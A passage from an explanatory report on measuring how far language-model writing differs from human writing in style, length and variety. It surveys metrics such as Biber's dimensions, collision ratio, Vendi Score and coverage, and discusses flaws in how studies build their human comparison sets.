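That conclusion doesn't follow, because a p-value above 0.25 doesn't show that there was no effect. The averages are also very noisy because a few extreme ratios dominate them. Headings contribute 87 of the 104.6 in OLMo-Instruct's average. If a thirteenfold increase isn't significant, the test could easily miss a real effect of post-training.

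Mahapatra's explanation is "context shift". Training text includes stories, forum posts and code, but people mostly ask chatbots to explain things. The model's answers therefore resemble explanatory documents, which have more headings and lists than the average document. Once this formatting starts, it also tends to continue, because the most likely text after one list item is another list item. Mahapatra acknowledges that the study didn't test this mechanism directly.

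The study's design also creates a context shift, because all 15 prompts ask for expository essays while the human rates come from many kinds of documents. This mismatch probably explains part of the lack of semicolons. The Pile contains a lot of program code, where semicolons end statements, and its semicolon rate is about six times Dolma's. Human essays on the same 15 topics would be a better reference set.

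### Biber's dimensions

Many features of style occur together. Stories, for example, tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and legal contracts have few of either. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber reduced 67 features of grammar and vocabulary to six dimensions using factor analysis, which finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together across texts. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its rates for the features in that dimension.

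| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | References that depend on the situation ("over there") | Explicit references |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in unplanned speech | Tightly integrated |

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček used these dimensions in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They split texts from a collection of contemporary British English after the first 500 words, gave a model the first part, and had it continue. They then compared the continuation with the human second part, which has the same author, topic and genre. The model's score on each dimension is:

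b = mean(human second part − model's continuation) / SE(human second part − human first part)

SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in an average. People also change style within a text, more on some dimensions than on others, so the divisor puts the dimensions on a common scale. On dimension 1, for example, the second parts of the human texts scored on average 1.5 points lower than the first parts, meaning they were more informational. To get one number per model, the benchmark squares the six scores, adds them up and takes the square root.

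The score divides the average shift by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a high score can come from a shift smaller than the normal difference between two halves of a text. For example, if the differences between the halves of 400 texts have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 5 / √400, or 0.25. An average shift of 2.5 points would then give a score of 10, although it is only half the standard deviation.

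Most models' continuations were more informational than the human ones (dimension 1), more explicit in their references (dimension 3) and less abstract (dimension 5). The shift on dimension 3 was the most consistent and was often very large. Models reproduced the human level of narrative (dimension 2) and of on-the-spot elaboration (dimension 6) fairly well. In a parallel test on Czech texts, the shifts were much larger.

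The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts, with an overall shift about as large as the one between the two human parts. Another base model, OpenAI's older davinci-002, did especially well on dimension 3. These results suggest that post-training does change style, contrary to Mahapatra's conclusion. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the post-trained models needed an instruction to continue the text and the base models didn't.

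Milička and colleagues also plotted individual texts, which showed patterns that the averages hide. Between GPT-3.5-turbo's chat version and its completion version, which continues a text without a chat format, the shifts on the first two dimensions were mostly in fiction, while press and academic texts barely moved. The post-trained Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its outputs for those had almost the same scores on dimensions 1 and 4, whatever the human originals were like.

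The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, also affected style. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo either a short request to continue in the same style or a leaked copy of the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The long prompt caused a large shift that was fairly even across genres. With it, GPT-3.5-turbo's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. Some of the difference may come from the placement of the request to continue the text. The long prompt didn't include this request, so the researchers added it after each text.

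*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* criticises tests that ask a model to continue a human-written opening, because the opening already contains the style that the model has to produce. The paper's own prompts describe only the situation, for example by giving the topic of a forum story and asking the model to write the opening. A model that continues a text well may still write in a very different style when it gets only a request.

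The benchmark's main scores are averages, so they can show a shift in style but not a narrower range. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) compared how much scores varied on three dimensions calculated from its own 200 texts. On the dimension related to narration, ChatGPT's texts scored as less narrative than the human ones and varied much less. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* added up the variances of all 67 of Biber's features. The seven models generally varied less than people in academic writing, how-to articles, stories and news, but more in spoken conversation. In academic writing, two of the seven were within the human range.

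### Measuring the variety of a whole set

Other measures summarise the variety of a set of texts in one number. The simplest use only the share of texts in each category. Suppose 50% of human texts are plain paragraphs, 30% contain a list and 20% have headings, while the model's shares are 80%, 15% and 5%.

The collision probability is the chance that two texts drawn at random fall into the same category. With *p* for each category's share, it is:

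C = Σ p²

The probability that two human texts share a layout is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and for the model's texts it is 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the human one, 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75, so two of the model's texts are 1.75 times as likely to share a layout as two human texts. A ratio above 1 means narrowing, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion.

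Entropy measures how unpredictable the category of a random text is:

H = −Σ p ln p

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret. It is called the effective number of categories because it is the number of equally common categories that would be just as unpredictable. The table adds three other invented models.

| Set | Plain | List | Headings | Effective number, exp(H) | Collision probability | Collision ratio |
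|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference set | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 0.38 | |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.665 | 1.75 |
| Model that favours headings | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 0.665 | 1.75 |
| Model that never uses headings | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 1.79 |
| Model with equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Neither measure depends on which layout is most common, so the model that favours headings gets the same results as the one that favours plain text. The collision ratio squares each category's share, so rare categories barely affect it. When the model stops using headings, the ratio rises only from 1.75 to 1.79, while the entropy-based effective number falls by 11%. Entropy therefore shows the loss of rare categories better, but it is harder to estimate from a small sample, which may contain no examples of a rare category.

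Long texts almost never match exactly, so their collision probability would be close to zero unless they were grouped. Skobelev and colleagues, who use the collision ratio to study fine-tuning, replace exact matches with a similarity score from 0 to 1. The collision probability then becomes the average similarity of two texts written for the same prompt. The score can measure any property, such as shared wording or program structure, but the ratio depends on which property is chosen.

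Many studies calculate similarity from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean embedding distance averages over all pairs of texts:

mean distance = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Here *eᵢ* and *eⱼ* are the two embeddings, and their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. A smaller mean distance than in the human set indicates narrowing.

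This average is less and less sensitive as variety increases. If a large set consists of equally common groups with nothing in common, its mean distance is 0.5 for two groups, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for 100. Going from ten groups to 100 barely changes the result. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that would give 2, 10 and 100 instead. It starts from a table of the similarities between all *n* texts, divides every entry by *n*, and finds the table's eigenvalues, written λ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how many independent patterns the similarities contain. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

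Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75. If texts with the same layout are treated as identical and all others as entirely different, the eigenvalues are the shares of texts with each layout. The score is then the effective number in the table, 2.80 for the human texts and 1.85 for the model's.

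The Vendi Score also detects when features always occur together. Suppose half of a model's texts are formal with headings and half are casual without them. If tone and layout each count for half of the similarity, the average similarity is 0.5 and the Vendi Score is 2. If all four combinations of tone and layout are instead equally common, the average similarity is still 0.5, but the Vendi Score rises to 2.83.

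The score does not require a reference set, so researchers can measure narrowing by calculating it separately for human and model sets of equal size and comparing the results. It also does not measure quality, so a set of random nonsense could score very highly. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using it alongside a quality measure.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of diversity on sets of texts whose variety they controlled. They changed the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread across them, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean embedding distance did worse than both,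 and Su and colleagues advise against using it. However, the results for individual measures changed with the embedding model, and the test covered only single sentences.

A better formula can't recover information that the embeddings lack. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the annotators' ratings of form (not statistically significant). One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators gave it the lowest possible rating for similarity of form. If a model put every answer into the same bulleted layout, embeddings of this kind might hardly reflect it.

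*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* uses Biber's features instead of embeddings and compares the sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the human set + average similarity within the model set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Unlike the collision ratio, MMD² also detects a shift, because a shift makes texts from the two sets less similar to each other. However, it doesn't separate the effect of a shift from that of narrowing. To see how large a discrepancy chance alone produces, the study repeatedly compared two samples of human texts. The MMD² between them was nearly always below about 0.0025, and all seven models exceeded that in all five kinds of text.

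### How much of the human range does a model cover?

Precision and recall separate two measurements that MMD combines. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the human range, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the model's range. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the usual method of estimating them, originally for images. The method represents each item as a point and draws a ball around it that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The area covered by all the balls approximates the set's range.

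*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) added coverage, which uses only the balls around the human texts:

- **Precision:** the share of model texts inside at least one human ball
- **Recall:** the share of human texts inside at least one model ball
- **Coverage:** the share of human balls that contain at least one model text

Text lengths make a simple example, with one dimension and *k* = 1. The five human texts from the earlier table had 20, 60, 150, 270 and 500 words, and the narrowed model's had 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220. The ball around the 150-word text runs from 60 to 240 words, because its nearest human neighbour is 90 words away. It contains all the model's texts, so precision is 100%. The balls around the model's texts cover only 170 to 230 words and contain no human text, so recall is zero. Coverage is 40%, because two of the five human texts, those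 with 150 and 270 words, have model texts inside their balls.

If the model's 220-word text were 900 words long instead, its nearest neighbour would be 690 words away, so its ball would run from 210 to 1,590 words and contain two human texts. Recall would rise from zero to 40%, although the model would still write nothing close to 270 or 500 words. Coverage would stay at 40%. It is less vulnerable to such outliers because the balls around the human texts don't depend on the model.

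*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) applies precision and recall to text. The first test used a reference set of world and sports news. One comparison set had only world news, and another had four topics, including business and science. MAUVE, which summarizes the gap between two text collections in one score, gave both sets almost the same result. Precision and recall distinguished the set that lacked a topic from the one with extra topics. In tests of language models, post-trained models had higher precision and lower recall than base models.

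Le Bronnec and colleagues found that these estimates levelled off only at about 3,000 texts per set, and that a larger *k* raised both measures towards 100%. Recall also doesn't measure how often a model uses each part of its range. In the layout example, the model uses all three layouts at least occasionally, so its true recall is 100% even though 80% of its texts are plain paragraphs.

Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on existing measures of this kind, and every measure failed many of the checks. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a modified version of coverage in response. A second human sample gives a useful baseline for any of these measures, because a perfect match doesn't always score 100%. With two equally large samples from the same human population, coverage would be only about 50% at *k* = 1, because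 a text's nearest neighbour is equally likely to come from either sample, and about 94% at *k* = 4.

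## How large is the gap between model and human texts?

Ju and colleagues compared texts on an unusually large scale: about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, 0.6 million news stories and 0.6 million ELI5 threads. Their five open models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, date from 2023 to early 2025. Besides sentence length, they compared five features:

- reading level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from sentence length and syllables per word
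- the number of different grammatical relations in a sentence, such as subject and object
- parse depth
- the Yngve score, which is high for sentences that branch to the left, such as those with a whole clause as their subject
- the number of different phrase types in a sentence

Average sentence length was within 13% of the human average for every model and kind of text. But sentence lengths varied less than in human texts in all three kinds of text, and very long sentences were rarer. The spread of the five other features was also smaller in 14 of the 15 combinations of feature and text type. The exception was parse depth in ELI5 texts.

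Most of these results appear only as plots, but the paper's appendix gives standard deviations for reading level:

| Texts | Mean grade | SD | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 8.2 | |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| News, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 2.7 | |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 2.1 | 0.78 |

The ratios for news may greatly overstate the narrowing. Ju and colleagues applied the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which adds 0.39 grades for every word in the average sentence, to uncleaned text. A 300-word list without full stops would count as one sentence and score about 120. If one human story in 200 scored that high and the rest had a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of the whole set would be 8.2. Llama 3.3's stories would then vary about as much as ordinary human ones. The Wikipedia ratio looks more reliable,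 and four other readability formulas give ratios between 0.70 and 0.84 for the same articles.

The average reading level rose for news and Wikipedia but fell for ELI5, where people try to explain things simply. Ju and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the character of each kind of text instead of writing everything in one neutral style. They also read some of the articles and noticed additions such as closing sentences praising the subject and short quotations from famous people.

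### Checking the word counts

For text length, the same study reports only averages.

| Texts | Human mean, words | Model means, words | Minimum set by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 535 | 718–941 | 500 |
| Wikipedia | 442 | 821–1,076 | 700 |
| ELI5 | 1,047 | 191–311 | 100 |

The ELI5 row probably compares single model answers with whole threads of human replies. The prompt asked for one reply, but a human ELI5 "article" averaged 56 sentences. Although the paper doesn't define "article", it most likely means all the replies in a thread combined. If so, the row doesn't show that the models wrote shorter answers than people.

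Many very short articles pull down the human average for Wikipedia. The readability analysis, which excluded texts of 100 words or fewer, has about 40% fewer human articles than the main sample but almost as many by Llama 2. The model's set therefore lacks very short articles, a clear case of tail loss that the prompt explains. When an article had fewer than 256 words, the model received all of it as the "opening" and was told to expand it to at least 700 words. If length explains all the exclusions, the remaining human articles average about 670 to 740 words, much closer to Llama 2's 821.

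A similar shift in length appears on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that, among articles not marked as adapted from Wikipedia, the median outline was about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found 21.8 citations per 1,000 words on Grokipedia, compared with 34.0 on Wikipedia. The number of citations also depended on article length more uniformly on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

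### Search queries with almost the same average length

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 1,000 real searches of the Danish national encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, then rewrote each query twice, once as keywords and once as a conversational question.

| Queries | Real | GPT-5.2 originals | Keyword rewrites | Conversational rewrites |
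|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| 1 word | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2–3 words | 18.5% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| 4–7 words | 42.2% | 4.3% | 57.9% | 8.5% |
| 8–15 words | 23.9% | 27.8% | 30.5% | 51.5% |
| 16 or more words | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| With a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

The average keyword rewrite is only half a word shorter than the average real query, but the rewrites include almost no very short or very long queries. Two random keyword rewrites fall into the same length band 44% of the time, compared with 28% for two random real queries, a collision ratio of 1.56.

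The instructions account for much of this. The prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo set a length of 5 to 10 words, which rules out one-word and very long queries, though about 11% of the rewrites still had three words or fewer. GPT-5.2 had no length limit, and its prompt included real queries as examples of style. But the prompt also required every query to make sense on its own, and 95% of the results had eight words or more.

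The rewrites also vary less in format. Two random real queries differ in whether they have a question mark 42% of the time, compared with only 3% for two conversational rewrites. Again, the prompt explicitly called for a question mark.

Matching the average length did not make the synthetic queries a good substitute for real ones. One search method has a model write a hypothetical answer to the query and then searches for similar text. This method raised the share of queries with results by 14 percentage points for real queries and 33 points for the keyword rewrites, compared with the best ordinary search. A developer who tested only the rewrites would therefore overestimate its benefit. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the difference mainly to the synthetic queries' wider vocabulary, which overlapped less with the encyclopedia's articles.

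### Simulated users

Developers also use models to play the user when they train or test a chatbot. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 such simulators. Two were models trained for this role, and the rest were general models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison had four steps:

1. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with a model-written summary of each user's goal.
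2. Each simulator received the goal and held a new conversation with an assistant.
3. Another model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including how the user made requests, reacted to answers and worded messages.
4. The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings, sorted them into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

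Their main measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets are spread across the clusters in the same way and rises as the sets overlap less. For a baseline, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
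| UserLM-8b, trained as a user | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than another group of real users did. UserLM-8b came closest on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

Mehri and colleagues then looked at which clusters contained mostly real or mostly simulated users. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced much of the problem-solving, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative, but rarely the terse messages and blunt instructions. It added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom expressed. The gap is therefore partly tail loss and partly a shift towards politeness, and a single divergence score can't separate the two.

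The simulators were often more like each other than like real users. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the gap with real users on coding only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the third step. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations or the users' messages instead of the descriptions, every simulator seemed close to real users. They argue that this closeness came from shared topics and wording, which the descriptions leave out. The simulators ranked similarly with other embedding models and numbers of clusters, but this doesn't show that the size of the gap is right. The real users had also talked to a different assistant than the simulators did, which may have affected their behavior.

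### One author over several years

A set of human texts can vary because different people wrote them or because each person's writing varies. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) examined variation within each person's writing. The study used 6,086 research abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles that 412 authors wrote between 2012 and 2024. For each text, three models that are now old wrote a counterpart with the same topic keywords and target length.

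The researchers averaged each author's texts by year and added up the distances between successive years, which they call drift. They then checked how often the human author's drift was greater than that of the matching model texts:

| Feature | DeepSeek V1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Emotion, personality and readability | 76% | 83% | 97% |
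| Word choice | 33% | 20% | 31% |

Most people's writing changed more than the models' in meaning and tone, but less in word choice. Giving the models summaries of what they had written for earlier years made little difference.

"Drift" suggests that an author's writing develops, but the data can't show this for every group. Each of the 100 research-abstract authors has five texts over five years, so each yearly "average" is a single abstract, and any two abstracts by one person will differ even if that person's style never changes. The Reddit authors have only about two posts per year. Shuffling the years would show how much of the drift is ordinary variation between texts. Even if all the drift is ordinary variation, the result is still evidence that the model texts vary less in meaning.

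Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human from model series by how irregularly 20 features changed from year to year. It was right 94% of the time. There were three model series for each human one, so always guessing "model" would have been right 75% of the time. With equal numbers of each, accuracy ranged from 91% to almost 100%, depending on the model. The most useful feature was average sentence length.

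### Fiction, personal stories and reviews

Two studies of style give similar estimates of how much less model texts vary than human texts. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared story continuations by people and models on simple features such as comma rate and word length. After the last stage of the model's training, the variance between stories was 0.73 times the human level (an SD ratio of about 0.85), and the spread had narrowed on six of seven features.

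*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had models rewrite people's personal stories and measured 58 features of style. Claude Sonnet reduced the variance of 78% of these features, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 60%. Claude's median reduction in variance was 26%, which gives an SD ratio of about 0.86. The models started from varied human drafts, so the results don't show how much their stories would vary if they wrote them from scratch.

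The gap is larger on other measures. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, the SD ratio for length was 0.41 when a model rewrote research abstracts. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.857 for a single model and 0.657 for people.

Models also differ from one another. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plotted the style of reviews by six models and by people on a two-dimensional map. Reviews by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 formed tight clusters, while those by some other models were more spread out. This is weak evidence about spread, because the mapping method, t-SNE, doesn't preserve the relative sizes of clusters.

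### When models vary as much as people, or more

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found that length varied more among model texts than among human ones. They asked 240 people recruited online whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge, a question from an English-language exam. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each, so the study measures variation within one prompt.

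| Writer | Mean words | SD | CV | SD ratio | CV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 33.3 | 0.12 | | |
| Four models together | 466 | 88.5 | 0.19 | 2.66 | 1.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 35.2 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 37.8 | 0.07 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 34.5 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 83.6 | 0.17 | 2.51 | 1.37 |

Taken together, the lengths of the models' texts are clearly over-dispersed, but much of that spread comes from differences between the models' averages. Three of the four models had about the same standard deviation as people but longer average lengths, so their texts varied less relative to the average. Only o4-mini varied more than people on both measures.

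The human figure is also artificially low. Participants were asked to write at least 250 words and received a flat fee, so they had little reason to write more. The shortest human essay had 247 words, and the average was only 23 words above the minimum. The models had the same minimum but usually wrote far more, so it restricted them less. Without a minimum, the lengths of the human essays would probably have varied more.

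Vocabulary gives a different result. Kendro and colleagues counted the different words in every stretch of 50 words. Human essays averaged 38.5, with a standard deviation of 1.9, while the models averaged between 41.3 and 45.0, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. Each model's essays therefore had a richer vocabulary than the human ones but varied less on this measure, with SD ratios between 0.30 and 0.43. When the four models are pooled, the ratio is 0.93, so their essays vary almost as much as the human ones.

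*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) found the same richer vocabulary in 18 recent models. It compared the models' emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages with human writing from before ChatGPT. The model texts had more diverse vocabulary in all 72 combinations of model and text type.

Model texts can repeat each other's phrases even when each text has a rich vocabulary. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about eight million words from various models with the same amount of human text. The number of different four-word sequences was 69% of the total in the model text and 89% in the human text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. Some of this repetition may come from the prompts, since texts written for similar prompts naturally share phrases.

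Roongta and colleagues also found over-dispersion in layout. In workplace chat, all 18 models varied paragraph length more than people did. However, the human messages came from the chat service Discord, where paragraphs within a message differed in length by only about 3.6 words on average. These messages weren't written in response to the models' tasks, so the result may partly reflect the tasks themselves.

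Models can also produce extreme lengths that people would not. In the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually stayed well below the maximum length requested, but three of its 1,120 replies had between 2,150 and 2,454 words when the prompt had asked for 25 to 70.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found over-dispersion in the grammar and vocabulary of spoken conversation. This finding doesn't cover length, because the study cut all its texts to about 400 tokens.

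The table below lists the main results. "Old" means that the models came out before mid-2025.

| Study | Texts | Models | Feature | Shift | Spread | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | News, Wikipedia, ELI5 | Llama and Mistral (old) | Sentence length | At most 13% | Narrower | Fewer very long sentences |
| Ju and colleagues | Wikipedia | Llama 2 (old) | Reading level | 1.6 grades higher | SD ratio 0.78 | Shorter |
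| Hussain and Nielbo | Keyword searches | GPT-3.5 Turbo (old) | Length | 0.5 words shorter | Collision ratio 1.56 | Almost no one-word queries |
| Mehri and colleagues | Simulated users | 24 models (mostly recent) | Behaviour | More polite | No separate measure | Few terse messages |
| Cao and colleagues | Texts by one author | Three models (old) | Change in meaning | No data | Less than 75–85% of authors | No data |
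| Cao and colleagues | Texts by one author | Three models (old) | Change in word choice | No data | More than 67–80% of authors | No data |
| *Voice Under Revision* | Rewritten personal stories | Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro (recent) | 58 style features | Similar direction in all models | Narrower on 60–78% of features | No data |
| Kendro and colleagues | Exam essays | Four ChatGPT models (old) | Length | 77–270 words longer | SD ratio 1.04–2.51 per model | Longest essay 675 words, human 490 |
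| Kendro and colleagues | Exam essays | Four ChatGPT models (old) | Vocabulary | Richer | SD ratio 0.30–0.43 per model | Fewer low values |
| Roongta and colleagues | Workplace chat | 18 models (recent) | Paragraph length within a text | No data | Wider in all 18 | No data |
| *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* | Spoken conversation | Seven open models (mostly old) | 67 language features | Different from human | Generally wider | No data |

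## When does the gap come from the comparison itself?

Some measured gaps come from how researchers choose and process the texts, not from how models write. A poor comparison can make model writing look more uniform than it is, or hide its uniformity.

### One model and many authors

Most studies compare one model with many human authors. The human spread then includes both differences between people and variation within each person's writing. These two variances add, as do the variances between and within prompts.

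Suppose the lengths of one person's answers to a request have a standard deviation of 40 words, and different people's average lengths have a standard deviation of 70. The whole group's answers then have a standard deviation of about 81 words. A model with a standard deviation of 40 words varies about half as much as the group, but as much as one person.

The right reference set depends on the claim. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* deliberately compares one model with several people, because most people hear from many others but consult the same chatbot. If a model's texts replace those of many authors, the group is the right comparison. To show that a model repeats itself more than a person does, researchers would need several answers from the same person to the same request. These are hard to collect because people remember their first answer.

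Researchers can also compare different models with different people. In the same study, 23 open models answered 390 prompts in 13 languages, and each prompt had about three human answers. Two answers from different models had an average embedding similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for answers from a single model and 0.657 for human answers. Using different models therefore removes slightly more than half of the gap. Answers from different models were still more alike than human answers in every language except Basque, where the human answers were more alike.

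*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared seven models from different developers with 102 people on standard creativity tests. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, and another asks for ten unrelated words. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were. Answers this short leave less room for shared habits of phrasing, which could make models look alike even if their ideas differed.

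### Different tasks

People write for many purposes, such as complaining, selling something or comforting a friend. If a researcher compares a mixed collection of human texts with a model's answers to one instruction, the human set will vary more even if the model answers exactly as people would. The mismatch between essay prompts and general training text in Mahapatra's study is an example. Giving the model the same requests that people answered removes this bias.

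*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human and model stories using prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. The human stories were consistently less alike than those from any one of the ten models. The leading commercial models could write stories that resembled human ones, but their stories varied less than the human stories did.

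Even when people and models answer the same requests, pooling the answers can hide a loss of variety. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between essays was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models.

The result for meaning is weak evidence that the models' ideas varied as much as people's. Both sets of essays covered the same topics, and most pairs were probably on different topics, so a model could get a high score even if it made the same argument every time it wrote on a given topic. To detect this, researchers have to compare only essays on the same topic and then average over topics.

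### Filtered and faulty texts

Researchers often clean a human reference set by limiting length, editing texts or keeping only the best-rated ones. This usually removes unusual texts, which reduces the human spread and hides the model's narrowing. The human set in this report's first table had texts of 20, 60, 150, 270 and 500 words. Keeping only texts of 50 to 300 words would reduce its standard deviation from 173 to 86 words. A model with a standard deviation of 86 words would then have an SD ratio of 1.00 instead of 0.50.

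Applying the same filter to both sets is fairer, but the comparison then shows only whether the model varies as much as people within the permitted range. It can't show whether the model has lost the extremes, because the filter removes them from both sets.

Incoherent model texts can also hide narrowing, because they vary widely. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, 245 of the 253 pairs of models gave answers more alike than people's. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models, which often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Researchers should check that texts make sense before counting differences between them as variety.

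The human set may also contain AI text, because people paid to write answers sometimes use a chatbot. This makes the two sets more alike and again hides narrowing. Wenger and Kenett excluded 12 of their 114 original participants as suspected bots. As a further check, they used answers that people had given in person to the same kinds of test before chatbots were common.

### The amount of text

Many diversity scores depend on how much text they cover. One common score divides the number of different words by the total number of words. If a writer chose at random from 1,000 equally common words, the score would be about 0.86 for a 300-word text and 0.20 for a 5,000-word text, although the writer's habits are the same.

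Researchers usually collect more texts from models than from people, and the models' texts are often longer. Both differences lower the models' diversity scores and exaggerate narrowing. Drawing equal amounts of text from each set solves the problem. Averaging the similarity over pairs of texts also works, because the expected average doesn't depend on the number of texts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* uses this method because it has 50 answers from each model to every prompt but only about three from people.

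Averaging over pairs doesn't remove the effect of text length, since two long texts have more chances to share words. In that study, the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. The researchers cut every answer to its first 500 characters and measured the overlap in four-character sequences again. The gap between models and people fell only from 0.141 to 0.138, so length probably explains little of it.

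Cutting texts is a rough control, however. It shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so the test mostly compared the openings of model answers with complete human answers. If models vary their openings less than the rest of their answers, cutting makes them look more uniform than they are. Asking the models for answers of human length would be better. Models rarely write such short answers without being asked. In 63% of the combinations of model and prompt, none of the 50 answers was that short.

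Rates also vary more among short texts, because a single semicolon in a 50-word text raises the rate from 0 to 20 per 1,000 words. If the human texts are shorter than the model's, the comparison exaggerates how much more uniform the model's writing is.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar human texts would be. This is the main issue in a dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers from different models were identical, such as a motto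 that two Qwen models wrote for a social media page about success.

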